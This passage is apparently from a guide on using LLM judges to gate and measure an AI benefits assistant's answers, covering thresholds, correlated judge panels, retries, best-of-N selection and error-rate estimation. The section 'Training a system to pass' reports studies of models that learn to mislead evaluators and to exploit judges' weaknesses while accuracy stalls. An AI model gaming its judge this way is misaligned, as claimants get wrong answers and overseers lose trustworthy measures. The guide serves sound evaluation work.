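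The formula also gives the catch rate needed to reach a target. To get from 8% wrong to 2% with a false alarm rate of 10%, the agency would need to catch 79% of wrong answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers used in training, reports that one LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. At those rates, 3.4% of the answers the agency released would be wrong, and the gate would block about 1,490 right answers a day. The review also reports that a scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At those rates, only 0.3% of released answers would be wrong, but the gate would block about 3,600 right answers a day. Benefits questions may be harder or easier to check than mathematics, and the wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificial.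 Even so, an error rate means little without the number of right answers blocked.

A gate can also lower the overall error rate while making the worst errors a larger share of the answers it releases. Suppose 300 of the 800 wrong answers are confident errors, and the gate catches 5% of those and 61% of the rest, or 40% of all wrong answers. It releases 8,760 answers, including 285 confident errors, so the share of confident errors rises from 3.0% to 3.3%. The share of any type of error falls only if the gate blocks a higher percentage of that type than of all answers, which here is 12.4%.

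### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold increases both rates. To see by how much, the agency needs a sample of answers that experts have labelled right or wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong answers released | Right answers blocked | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 2% | 640 | 184 | 6.6% |
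| 70 | 40% | 10% | 480 | 920 | 5.5% |
| 80 | 60% | 25% | 320 | 2,300 | 4.4% |
| 90 | 75% | 45% | 200 | 4,140 | 3.8% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 blocks about five more right answers for every extra wrong one it stops. The ratio rises to about nine going from 70 to 80, and to about fifteen going from 80 to 90. If the agency thinks a released wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a blocked right one, it should set the threshold at 80.

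Somebody has to choose that ratio, and a product's default threshold can't reflect it. The agency should also measure the final rates on answers it did not use to pick the threshold, because a threshold usually performs a little better on the sample used to pick it than it will in service.

### Averages that hide an error

Many gates apply the threshold to an average of several scores. Suppose the agency scores each answer from 0 to 1 on fluency, coherence, completeness and correctness, weights the four scores equally, and releases answers that average at least 0.7.

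| | Fluency | Coherence | Completeness | Correctness | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished false answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Released |
| Terse true answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.675 | Blocked |

The judge has correctly identified the false answer and given it the lowest possible mark for correctness, yet the gate releases it.

Giving correctness more weight helps only partly. An answer that gets zero for correctness and full marks for everything else scores 1 minus the correctness weight, so that weight has to exceed 0.3 to keep the answer below 0.7. With a weight of 0.4, the terse true answer scores 0.74 and the false one 0.6, so the true answer ranks higher. But a polished answer that scores 0.3 for correctness would still pass, at 0.72.

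A separate minimum for correctness is safer. If the agency requires at least 0.8, polish can't make up for a lower correctness score. The agency must also stop applying the old average, or the terse true answer will still fail. It could set low minimums for the other scores, say 0.3, to stop only garbled or nearly empty answers.

Each additional minimum score blocks more correct answers. Four minimums that each block 5% of correct answers would together block about 19% if they acted independently. A minimum for correctness also depends on the correctness score being accurate. If the judge gives 0.9 for correctness to an answer with a false deadline, the answer passes under either rule.

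### Scores bunched at the top

A threshold works best when scores are spread out. Two of the judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, open models from 2024 and 2025, scored even the worse answer in each pair between 7 and 8 out of 10 on average. One large Llama model gave both answers the same mark in about 42% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale.

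Bunched scores leave the agency with few thresholds to choose from. Suppose a scorer gives nearly every answer an 8, 9 or 10. A threshold of 9 might block 25% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while a threshold of 10 might block 90% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. The agency may want a result in between, but no threshold gives one.

The marks also changed between runs. When the researchers had each judge score the same answer ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common mark only 70% to 80% of the time. An answer near the threshold could therefore pass on one run and fail on another.

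One remedy is to average all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each before it writes one. A judge that gives 60% to a 9 and 40% to an 8 produces 8.6, and one that gives 90% to a 9 and 10% to a 10 produces 9.1, though both would most likely have written "9". The weighted score is the same on every run and rarely ties. With most judges it identified the better answer as often as the written mark did, or somewhat more often, but it did poorly with one judge whose probabilities were unreliable. The method also requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it doesn't make a fluency score measure correctness.

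### Panels of judges that share errors

Adding judges seems an obvious way to raise the catch rate. If three judges each miss 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same answer only 2.7% of the time. (The false alarms add up too. At 10% each, at least one judge would flag 27% of the right answers.)

Real judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had models from three families check a small model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Individually, the judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the answers. All three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with the roughly 24% expected if they had judged independently at those rates.

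A formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like a groundedness check. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

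The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be debatable.

Better judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A more independent panel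 is not always more accurate, though, since the original panel of three reached 93.3%.

Confident errors that judges share matter most for a gate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the LLM judges repeated one decision model's wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, and did the same for a second decision model, Jev, in 96%. If the errors had been independent, both figures would have been about 50%. These were mistakes in applying rubrics to essays, conversations and other texts, not only factual mistakes. Still, before paying for a second judge, the agency should measure how many planted errors it catches that the first one missed. A judge that sees different evidence, such as the result of a separate search, seems more likely to catch additional errors than another model with the same prompt.

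### Retrying until an answer passes

So far the assistant has had one attempt at each question. Many systems instead keep generating answers until one passes the gate.

If the assistant's errors vary at random from one attempt to the next, the error rate among released answers stays at 5.5% with retries, and nearly every claimant gets an answer. But suppose the assistant gets the same 800 questions wrong every time, perhaps because the guidance page is out of date, and the scorer's verdict varies with the wording. A scorer with a catch rate of 40% blocks three attempts in a row only 6.4% of the time. With up to three attempts, the gate releases 749 wrong answers instead of 480, and the error rate rises from 5.5% to 7.5%. Retries also let through nearly all of the 920 right answers that the gate would have blocked, so they look like an improvement on a dashboard.

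In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then used a fuller set to check whether that program worked. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the first set and failed the second. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

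Stroebl and colleagues then counted a working program as a gain of 1 and a faulty one that passed as a loss of up to 8. The best limit on attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard. When the loss from a faulty program exceeded the gain from a working one, the best limit for a weak model could be zero attempts. An agency that wants to allow retries should set a low limit and compare the error rate of answers that passed on the first attempt with that of answers that passed on later ones.

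Sending the judge's complaints back to the assistant before each retry adds a further risk if the judge has not seen the source.

### Choosing the best of many

Another design generates several answers at once and releases the one with the highest score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), choosing the answer that a judge scored highest out of four raised quality by 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. However, the language model that graded the chosen answers came from the same family as one of the two judges, so that judge and the grader may have given high scores to the same traits.

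Zhou tested the same design on 120 programming problems, where running a program shows whether it works. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked. When the judge picked from 16 candidates, the gap was 59 points, and the programs it chose worked 29% of the time, hardly more than the 27% for a single candidate.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains why the results differ. With many candidates, the winner comes from the very top of the scale, so the average scores of right and wrong answers hardly matter. Suppose the assistant is wrong 8% of the time, and 2% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones get a perfect score. About 30% of the perfect-scoring answers are then wrong, even if right answers score higher on average. With enough candidates,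 the winner nearly always has a perfect score, so claimants would get wrong answers about 30% of the time instead of 8%.

Bunched scores cause a milder failure. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the top mark, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74, so the agency would gain nothing on average from generating four answers instead of one.

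A judge that does well on pairs may also do worse on larger sets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound result from a group than at comparing it with a single flawed one. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since each extra candidate is another chance for a flawed answer to score highest.

### Training a system to pass

Training a model on a judge's approval optimizes for the score far more strongly than retries do. The best-known early evidence involved human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score well with a program that imitated people's ratings, then asked people to check its answers to questions about long stories. The evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterward, although the model was right about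 as often as before. On programming tasks, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious flaws in the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program that gave the rewards never received the story, and the model received such a short piece of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to persuade. They repeated one version of the training with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or the version of the training that produced the 41.0% and 65.1% figures.

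Their criticism makes the study weak evidence about ordinary training. The study is still a fair warning to an agency, because a team that tunes its assistant against a judge that lacks the guidance recreates the flawed setup.

Later experiments with LLM judges showed the same pattern. Zhou had a model write answers to school mathematics problems, judge them without a reference answer, and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training, 55% compared with 44% before, even though all three had to agree.

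Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points, and a set of factual questions with 89% accuracy showed no inflation. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the worst case for the benefits assistant, the gate would let every wrong answer through and still block 10% of the right ones, leaving 8.8% of released answers wrong.

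In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on harder mathematics problems against a weaker judge. The judge's approval kept rising after the model's accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. A team without reference answers would have seen only the rising score and not known when to stop training. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments, because otherwise it won nearly every case by writing more.

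A stronger judge is not a complete check either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that gave a score without reasoning first. The models' scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from a stronger judge began to fall. Models trained against judges that reasoned first also scored well with the stronger judge, but they did so by learning to exploit its weaknesses.

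To fix this, Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. The share of the trained model's wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 72% to 1%, even though the answer under review was in the prompt throughout. Merely telling the judge to recompute the result had left the rate at 72%. The method depends on a judge that can answer the question. In the programming test, it helped every larger judge but made the smallest one slightly worse. For the benefits assistant, the judge would read the guidance and write down the deadline before comparing it with the assistant's answer, though an outdated page would still mislead it.

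An agency that never trains a model can create the same pressure by rewriting its prompts and keeping whichever version passes the gate most often. It should set aside some questions with reference answers and never use them for tuning. If the pass rate rises but accuracy on those questions does not, the assistant has learned to pass the gate without answering more accurately. People can also deliberately manipulate LLM judges, which calls for separate security testing.

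### Declining to answer

When the gate blocks an answer and the system does not retry, the claimant gets either a message that the assistant cannot help or a reply from a staff member.

Declining is better than answering when the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means

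p > h / (b + h).

If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, *p* has to exceed 91%. At 92% overall, the assistant barely qualifies. On a topic where it is right only 85% of the time, a gate with a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10% would raise the accuracy of the answers it lets through to 89.5%, still too low. The agency should have the assistant decline that whole topic until somebody improves the guidance or the search.

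Blocking answers does harm that an error rate does not measure. At the threshold of 70, the gate blocks 1,240 answers a day, 920 of which are right. Some of those claimants will phone the agency, some will ask a general chatbot with no access to the guidance, and some will give up on a payment they are owed. Blocking may also harm people with complicated circumstances, if the scorer marks down long or unusual answers. The agency should report the share of questions left unanswered next to the error rate, since a gate can reach almost any error rate by blocking enough answers.

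### Referring answers to a person

Referral avoids some of those losses but takes staff time. Checking 1,240 answers at five minutes each would take about 103 hours a day, or 14 full-time staff. The staff would find 320 wrong answers, one for every 19 minutes of work, compared with one every 63 minutes if they checked answers at random. Raising the threshold to 80 would more than double the work, to 2,780 answers and about 31 staff.

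Staff will also miss some errors. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes per question and misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers about stories even before the training. They misjudged 31% of the programs, with ten minutes for each. Benefits staff who know the rules and have the right page open should do much better. But if they approved 30% of the wrong answers referred to them and corrected the rest, 576 of the day's 10,000 answers would still be wrong. Having staff look up the rule before they read the assistant's answer might help, as it did for Zhou's judges, though Zhou did not test people.

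To save time, a team might send only the answers its scorer is unsure about for further review. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a version of this in which Jev, a cheap decision model, passed its uncertain cases to a more expensive LLM judge. Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones only moderately, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 on six sets of ratings, and no better than chance on a seventh. With ordinary LLM judges as the second stage, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, but it often cut costs by more than half.

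A human reviewer may be less likely than a second model to repeat the scorer's mistakes, but can correct only the answers sent for review. If the scorer passes a false deadline with high confidence, the answer never reaches the review queue. The agency can reserve some staff time to check answers that passed the gate and contain a date, an amount or an eligibility rule.

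## Measuring the error rate in service

Staff who check answers that passed the gate can also estimate how often claimants receive a wrong one. The gate's figures cannot replace that estimate. An average score of 87 out of 100 does not mean that 87% of answers are right, and the share of answers that a scorer flags can be far from the error rate. A scorer that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would flag 14.8% of the benefits assistant's answers, although only 8% are wrong.

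### Drawing the sample

To measure the error rate, the agency needs a random sample of answers. The software can select answers at random before the gate scores them, and store each one with its question, the pages supplied, the model version and the gate's decision.

According to the Government Digital Service, GOV.UK Chat's live monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. This is a good way to find problems quickly, but flagged answers are not a random sample, so their error rate can be very different from the rate among all answers.

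The sample should include blocked answers too. Suppose the gate uses the threshold of 70, at which it releases 8,760 answers a day and blocks 1,240. Over a month, staff check 500 released answers and 100 blocked ones. (The results are invented.)

| | Answers a day | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 8,760 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 438 |
| Blocked | 1,240 | 100 | 26 (26%) | 322 |
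| All | 10,000 | 600 | | 760 (7.6%) |

The 5% is the error rate claimants experience. With the blocked answers, the agency can also estimate the gate's catch rate in service at 322 out of 760, or 42%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, about 31% to 55%, but the estimate is based on the assistant's own mistakes rather than planted ones. At five minutes per answer, the 600 checks take 50 hours.

### How precise the estimate is

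If *p* is the share of wrong answers in a random sample of *n*, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

For 25 errors in 500 answers, this gives 5% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, or roughly 3% to 7%. The width of this range depends on how many answers the agency checks and hardly at all on how many the assistant gives in total. To halve the width, the agency would have to check four times as many answers.

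The formula fails when staff find no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. Suppose they check 300 answers and all are right. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A perfect sample of 300 is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, or 88 wrong answers a day among those released. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. To support a claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the agency would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

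Both calculations assume that errors occur independently. Answers from the same conversation, or based on the same outdated page, tend to be wrong together, which makes the true interval wider. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, handled a similar problem by drawing whole papers at random 10,000 times and recalculating its result each time. The agency could do the same with whole conversations and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

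### Deciding what counts as an error

The agency has to define an error before anyone starts checking, because the definition affects the measured rate. *Beyond human ears* reports that some studies of AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, find made-up content at rates of around 1–3%, but that the rates vary with the method and the definition. Some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

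For the benefits assistant, the checker should compare the answer with the rule in force on the day the assistant gave it, not with the page the software supplied, which may be outdated. The agency also has to decide how to count a true answer that leaves something out, and whether a refusal counts as an answer.

A single error rate counts a wrong link and a wrong deadline equally, so the checkers should also grade severity. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors rate an AI scribe's errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if left uncorrected. Confusing two kinds of heart test got a 2, and wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes got a 4.

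A simpler scale might be enough for benefits advice. The table divides the 25 errors from the example into three grades.

| Grade | Example | Errors in 500 | Share, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong name for a form, but the right link | 14 | 2.8% (1.7–4.6%) |
| Moderate | Claimant sends a document nobody needs | 8 | 1.6% (0.8–3.1%) |
| Serious | Claimant could lose money or miss a deadline | 3 | 0.6% (0.2–1.7%) |

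These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula for small numbers. The estimate for serious errors is the one the agency most needs, but it is the least precise. At 8,760 released answers a day, the interval runs from about 18 to about 150 serious errors a day.

### Checking more of the high-stakes answers

The agency can get a better estimate of serious errors by checking more of the answers likely to contain them. Suppose 20% of released answers contain an amount, a deadline or an eligibility rule. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 100 such answers. The agency could instead check 250 answers of this kind and 250 of the rest.

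If staff find 30 errors in the first group (12%) and 10 in the second (4%), the overall error rate is not 40 out of 500, or 8%, because the sample contains far too many high-stakes answers. Each group has to count according to its share of the traffic:

0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.6%.

The interval for the high-stakes group would run from 9% to 17%, compared with 7% to 20% for only 100 such answers at the same error rate. The margin on the overall estimate would grow only from 2.0 to 2.1 points. The method works only if the agency selects answers at random within each group and knows each group's share of the traffic.

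### Errors by the checkers

Human checkers also have a catch rate and a false alarm rate. If they miss 30% of the wrong answers and wrongly fail 1% of the right ones, an assistant that is wrong 8% of the time will appear to be wrong 6.5% of the time, and a larger sample will not correct this underestimate.

Having two people independently mark some of the same answers will reveal part of the problem. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers marked answers on Korean fire-safety law with the official answer and the relevant legal texts in front of them, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. If two benefits experts agree much less than this, the definition of an error may be unclear, and the agency should settle the disputed cases and write down the reasons before the next round.

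Two checkers can also agree because both like how an answer reads. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, found that AI-written notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them, even though the notes can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment. Untrained readers showed a similar preference in Wu and Aji's study.

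To limit this effect, the software can hide the formatting and the gate's score, and checkers can look up the rule first. They should mark each factual claim as true or false without grading overall quality. The agency can also add 40 answers with planted errors to those being checked. If the checkers pass 12 of them, they are missing roughly 30% of errors of that kind, and the published error rate is probably too low.

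### Using a judge to extend the human sample

To save staff time, the agency might let a judge model mark thousands of answers and report the share it flags. That share can be corrected if the agency knows the judge's two rates. Let *π* be the true share of wrong answers, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The judge flags a share *c* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, so

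flagged share = cπ + f(1 − π) = f + (c − f)π.

Solving for *π* gives

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (c − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

This example uses numbers from the study of fire-safety law. GPT-4o judged answers against the official ones, and people judged the same answers. The table gives each combination of their judgments as a share of all answers.

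| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the answer | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge flagged the answer | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People marked 28.0% of the answers as wrong and 72.0% as right. The judge flagged 96.8% of the wrong answers (its catch rate) and 15% of the right ones (its false alarm rate), which were 27.1% and 10.8% of all answers. Using the judge's raw result would therefore have given an error rate of 37.9%, even though the judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers.

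Suppose the same judge later flags 20% of a new batch. The estimated error rate is

(20% − 15%) / (96.8% − 15%) = 6.1%.

Most of the flagged answers would be false alarms, and a team that reported 20% would be overstating the error rate more than threefold.

The 6.1% also needs an interval that reflects uncertainty about the judge's rates as well as the flagged share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Suppose people had marked 180 answers right and 70 wrong to measure the judge's rates, and the judge then flagged 400 of 2,000 new answers. The interval would run from 0% to about 12%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, so having the judge mark 20,000 more answers would hardly narrow it.

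Human checks alone give a better estimate here. If people checked 250 random answers from the new batch and found 15 errors, the estimate would be 6%, with an interval from 4% to 10%. When few answers are wrong, a judge with many false alarms adds little to the human checks. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than human checks alone. They suggest first labelling about ten right and ten wrong answers to decide how many more of each to label. For an assistant that is usually right, most of the labels should go to right answers, because those labels are used to estimate the false alarm rate.

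### When the correction fails

The formula is accurate only if the judge's rates have not changed since they were measured. With the legal judge and a flagged share of 20%, the estimated error rate is 6.1%. If the judge's false alarm rate had drifted from 15% to 10%, the true error rate would be 11.5%, and if it had drifted to 20%, there would be no errors at all. Changes in the catch rate matter less when errors are rare. A fall from 96.8% to 80% would raise the estimate only to 7.7%.

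The rates can change if the provider updates the judge, claimants start asking about a new benefit, or a new assistant writes longer answers that the judge treats differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments after measuring its classifier on 164 pairs, and lists constant rates among the assumptions. If the flagged share falls below the false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means the measured rates no longer apply.

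Rates from a planted-error test can mislead in the same way. In an earlier example, the agency's correctness score caught 65% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, with a false alarm rate of 8%. If the score flagged 12% of live answers, the formula would give an error rate of 7% using the catch rate for planted errors and 12.5% using the catch rate for natural ones. The agency should measure the catch rate on natural errors before it uses the formula.

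The correction also fails when the catch rate and the false alarm rate are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In the planted-error test, the completeness score had a catch rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 7%. If it flagged 7.2% of live answers, the formula would give an error rate of 10%, and if it flagged 8%, the formula would give 50%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that, at a minimum, the catch rate must exceed the false alarm rate. If the two are equal, the flagged share is the same whatever the error rate, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate.

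A judge that flags almost nothing causes a related problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one case it flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. If such a judge did flag one conversation in ten, the true failure rate might be between 29% and 56%. The study presents these figures as an illustration, because it measured the catch rate on kinds of failure and not on single replies. Still, it rightly concludes that a low flag rate alone can't show whether a gate has a good assistant behind it or a poor scorer.

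### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, called prediction-powered inference, starts from the human sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and a refined version, PPI++, in 2024. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the refined version in a form that suits the agency:

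estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flagged share overall − judge's flagged share in the sample).

Suppose the assistant gives 300,000 answers in a month and the judge marks them all, while staff check a random 500 and find 34 wrong, or 6.8%. The judge flags 50 of those 500 answers (10%), including 27 of the 34 wrong ones, but it flags 11% of all 300,000. The sample therefore seems to have a slightly lower error rate than the full month, so the method adjusts the staff's 6.8% upward.

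The weight *λ* determines how far. The software sets it to make the interval as narrow as possible, giving more weight to a judge whose verdicts follow the human ones closely. Here *λ* is about 0.52, so the estimate is

6.8% + 0.52 × (11% − 10%) = 7.3%.

The margin of error shrinks from 2.2 percentage points to 1.7. Staff would have had to check about 820 answers to get the same precision without the judge, so using it saved them about 27 hours of work.

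If the agency used a fluency score with equal catch and false alarm rates, *λ* would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to the human estimate. A useless scorer therefore does little harm with this method, whereas it can make the correction formula produce almost any number. The method also works with scores on a scale, so the agency does not have to convert them to pass or fail first.

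Prediction-powered estimates require the agency to keep checking random samples of current answers. Lee and colleagues found that these estimates can become biased when the human-checked answers differ from the live ones, for example because they include more wrong answers. The correction formula still works despite such a difference, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. This makes it useful just after a change of assistant, before staff have checked a new sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one set of judge rates can in principle be used for several models, again if the rates do not change. This is a strong assumption, because a new model may well make subtler mistakes than the old one. The agency should treat the estimate as provisional until human checks replace it.

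Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that the team selects answers to check without regard to earlier results. If staff check extra answers on whichever topic looks worst, the agency needs either a newer version that allows for this or a separate random sample for the published figure.

### When the model, the guidance or the evidence changes

An error rate applies only to the version of the system, the mix of questions and the set of pages it was measured on. GOV.UK Chat's software and search method have changed since the first prototype in July 2023, and the Government Digital Service built the system so that the team can switch to new models as they appear. The agency should record the version with every sampled answer and start a new estimate after each major change.

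Monthly samples may be too small to show that a change has done harm. If the error rate rose from 5% to 8%, two samples of 500 would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. A fixed set of test questions with reference answers, run before and after the change, is more sensitive because both versions answer the same questions. The agency still needs the monthly samples, since the fixed questions will gradually become less like the ones claimants ask.

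After a rule change, such as a rise in the earnings limit for carer's support, staff can search the log for every answer that gave the old limit since the change took effect. The agency can then correct last month's error rate and may be able to contact the claimants who received those answers.

Complaints, successful appeals and corrections by staff arrive weeks or months after the wrong answer was given. They are poor evidence of the error rate, because a claimant who received a confident but wrong answer may never find out, and someone who lost £200 is more likely to complain than someone who followed a wrong link. An agency could give hundreds of wrong answers a day and receive no complaints for a month. But complaints can expose errors that the checkers missed. If an upheld complaint shows that checkers marked a false rule as right, the agency should recheck all the sampled answers on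 that topic and revise the published error rate.

### Accuracy figures from two deployments

Subject experts and automated tools were used together to measure GOV.UK Chat's accuracy, which was 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, which is a stricter test than whether it contained a false statement. In the trial within the GOV.UK app, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions that the tool was meant to cover. If those reviews produced the 90%, and if people checked every answer, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points. The Government Digital Service published the figure without a confidence interval or a breakdown of errors by severity, so readers cannot tell how often users receive seriously wrong answers.

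The tool also answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer. Both figures predate the public launch in May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) describes the live tool as monitored and evaluated for accuracy. An error rate from live use would be more informative than the pilot rate, because the public may ask different questions.

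The study by Taylor and colleagues describes the errors in more detail but has a weaker sample. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them.

| Problem in the draft note | Notes affected |
|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have written | 64 (18.0%) |
| Made-up content | 41 (11.5%) |
| Real content included or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) |
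| Biased wording or selection | 4 (1.1%) |
| Any error rated 4 or 5 for severity | 19 (5.3%) |

The 95% interval for the serious errors would be 3% to 8% if the notes were a random sample. They were not quite a random sample, because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and most evaluated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Each doctor also checked notes of their own appointments, so they knew things an outsider would not, but nobody else could catch what they missed. These figures are for drafts from 2024, before the doctors corrected them, so they don't measure how many errors ended up in patients' records.

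Such self-checks are common. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on doctors to audit random samples of their own notes, and reports that independent validation is difficult because the products are proprietary. *From authoring to editing* notes that published studies have not measured whether doctors catch the errors in AI-written notes, and that most error rates come from validation studies instead of everyday use. A hospital could measure how often errors get past its doctors by having a second doctor compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

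The Davis team also considered a signal that takes less work to collect, the share of words that doctors changed. The median was 9%, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so the figure probably reflects personal habits as much as accuracy. Doctors left 15% of the notes unedited, which may mean that some were perfect and others went unread. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat editing as a secondary indicator, useful mainly for spotting changes in how carefully doctors review.

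### Errors that outsiders found

Two months after GOV.UK Chat's launch, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested it with common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (Tax Adviser, 2026) reports that the tool gave a full and useful answer about when someone with bank interest needs to file a tax return. But it also said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large amount. The tool also said that a person with a £33,000 pension would not have to repay a winter fuel payment, although the rule depends on total taxable income.

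The group found the tool less reliable on tax than the official 90%. It published no error rate, and its questions, chosen by tax specialists, may be harder than those the public asks. The official figure and the group's finding can both be true, because a tool can be right 90% of the time overall and much less often on tax. Publishing the error rate by topic, with enough checked answers in each, would have helped taxpayers judge when to be careful.

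The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave the unit that collects overdue taxes a chatbot with preprogrammed replies and a live chat staffed by employees. According to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS expanded the programme without assessing the accuracy of either. The auditors found that 29 of the chatbot's responses were inadequate, as was its handling of 44 keywords or questions.

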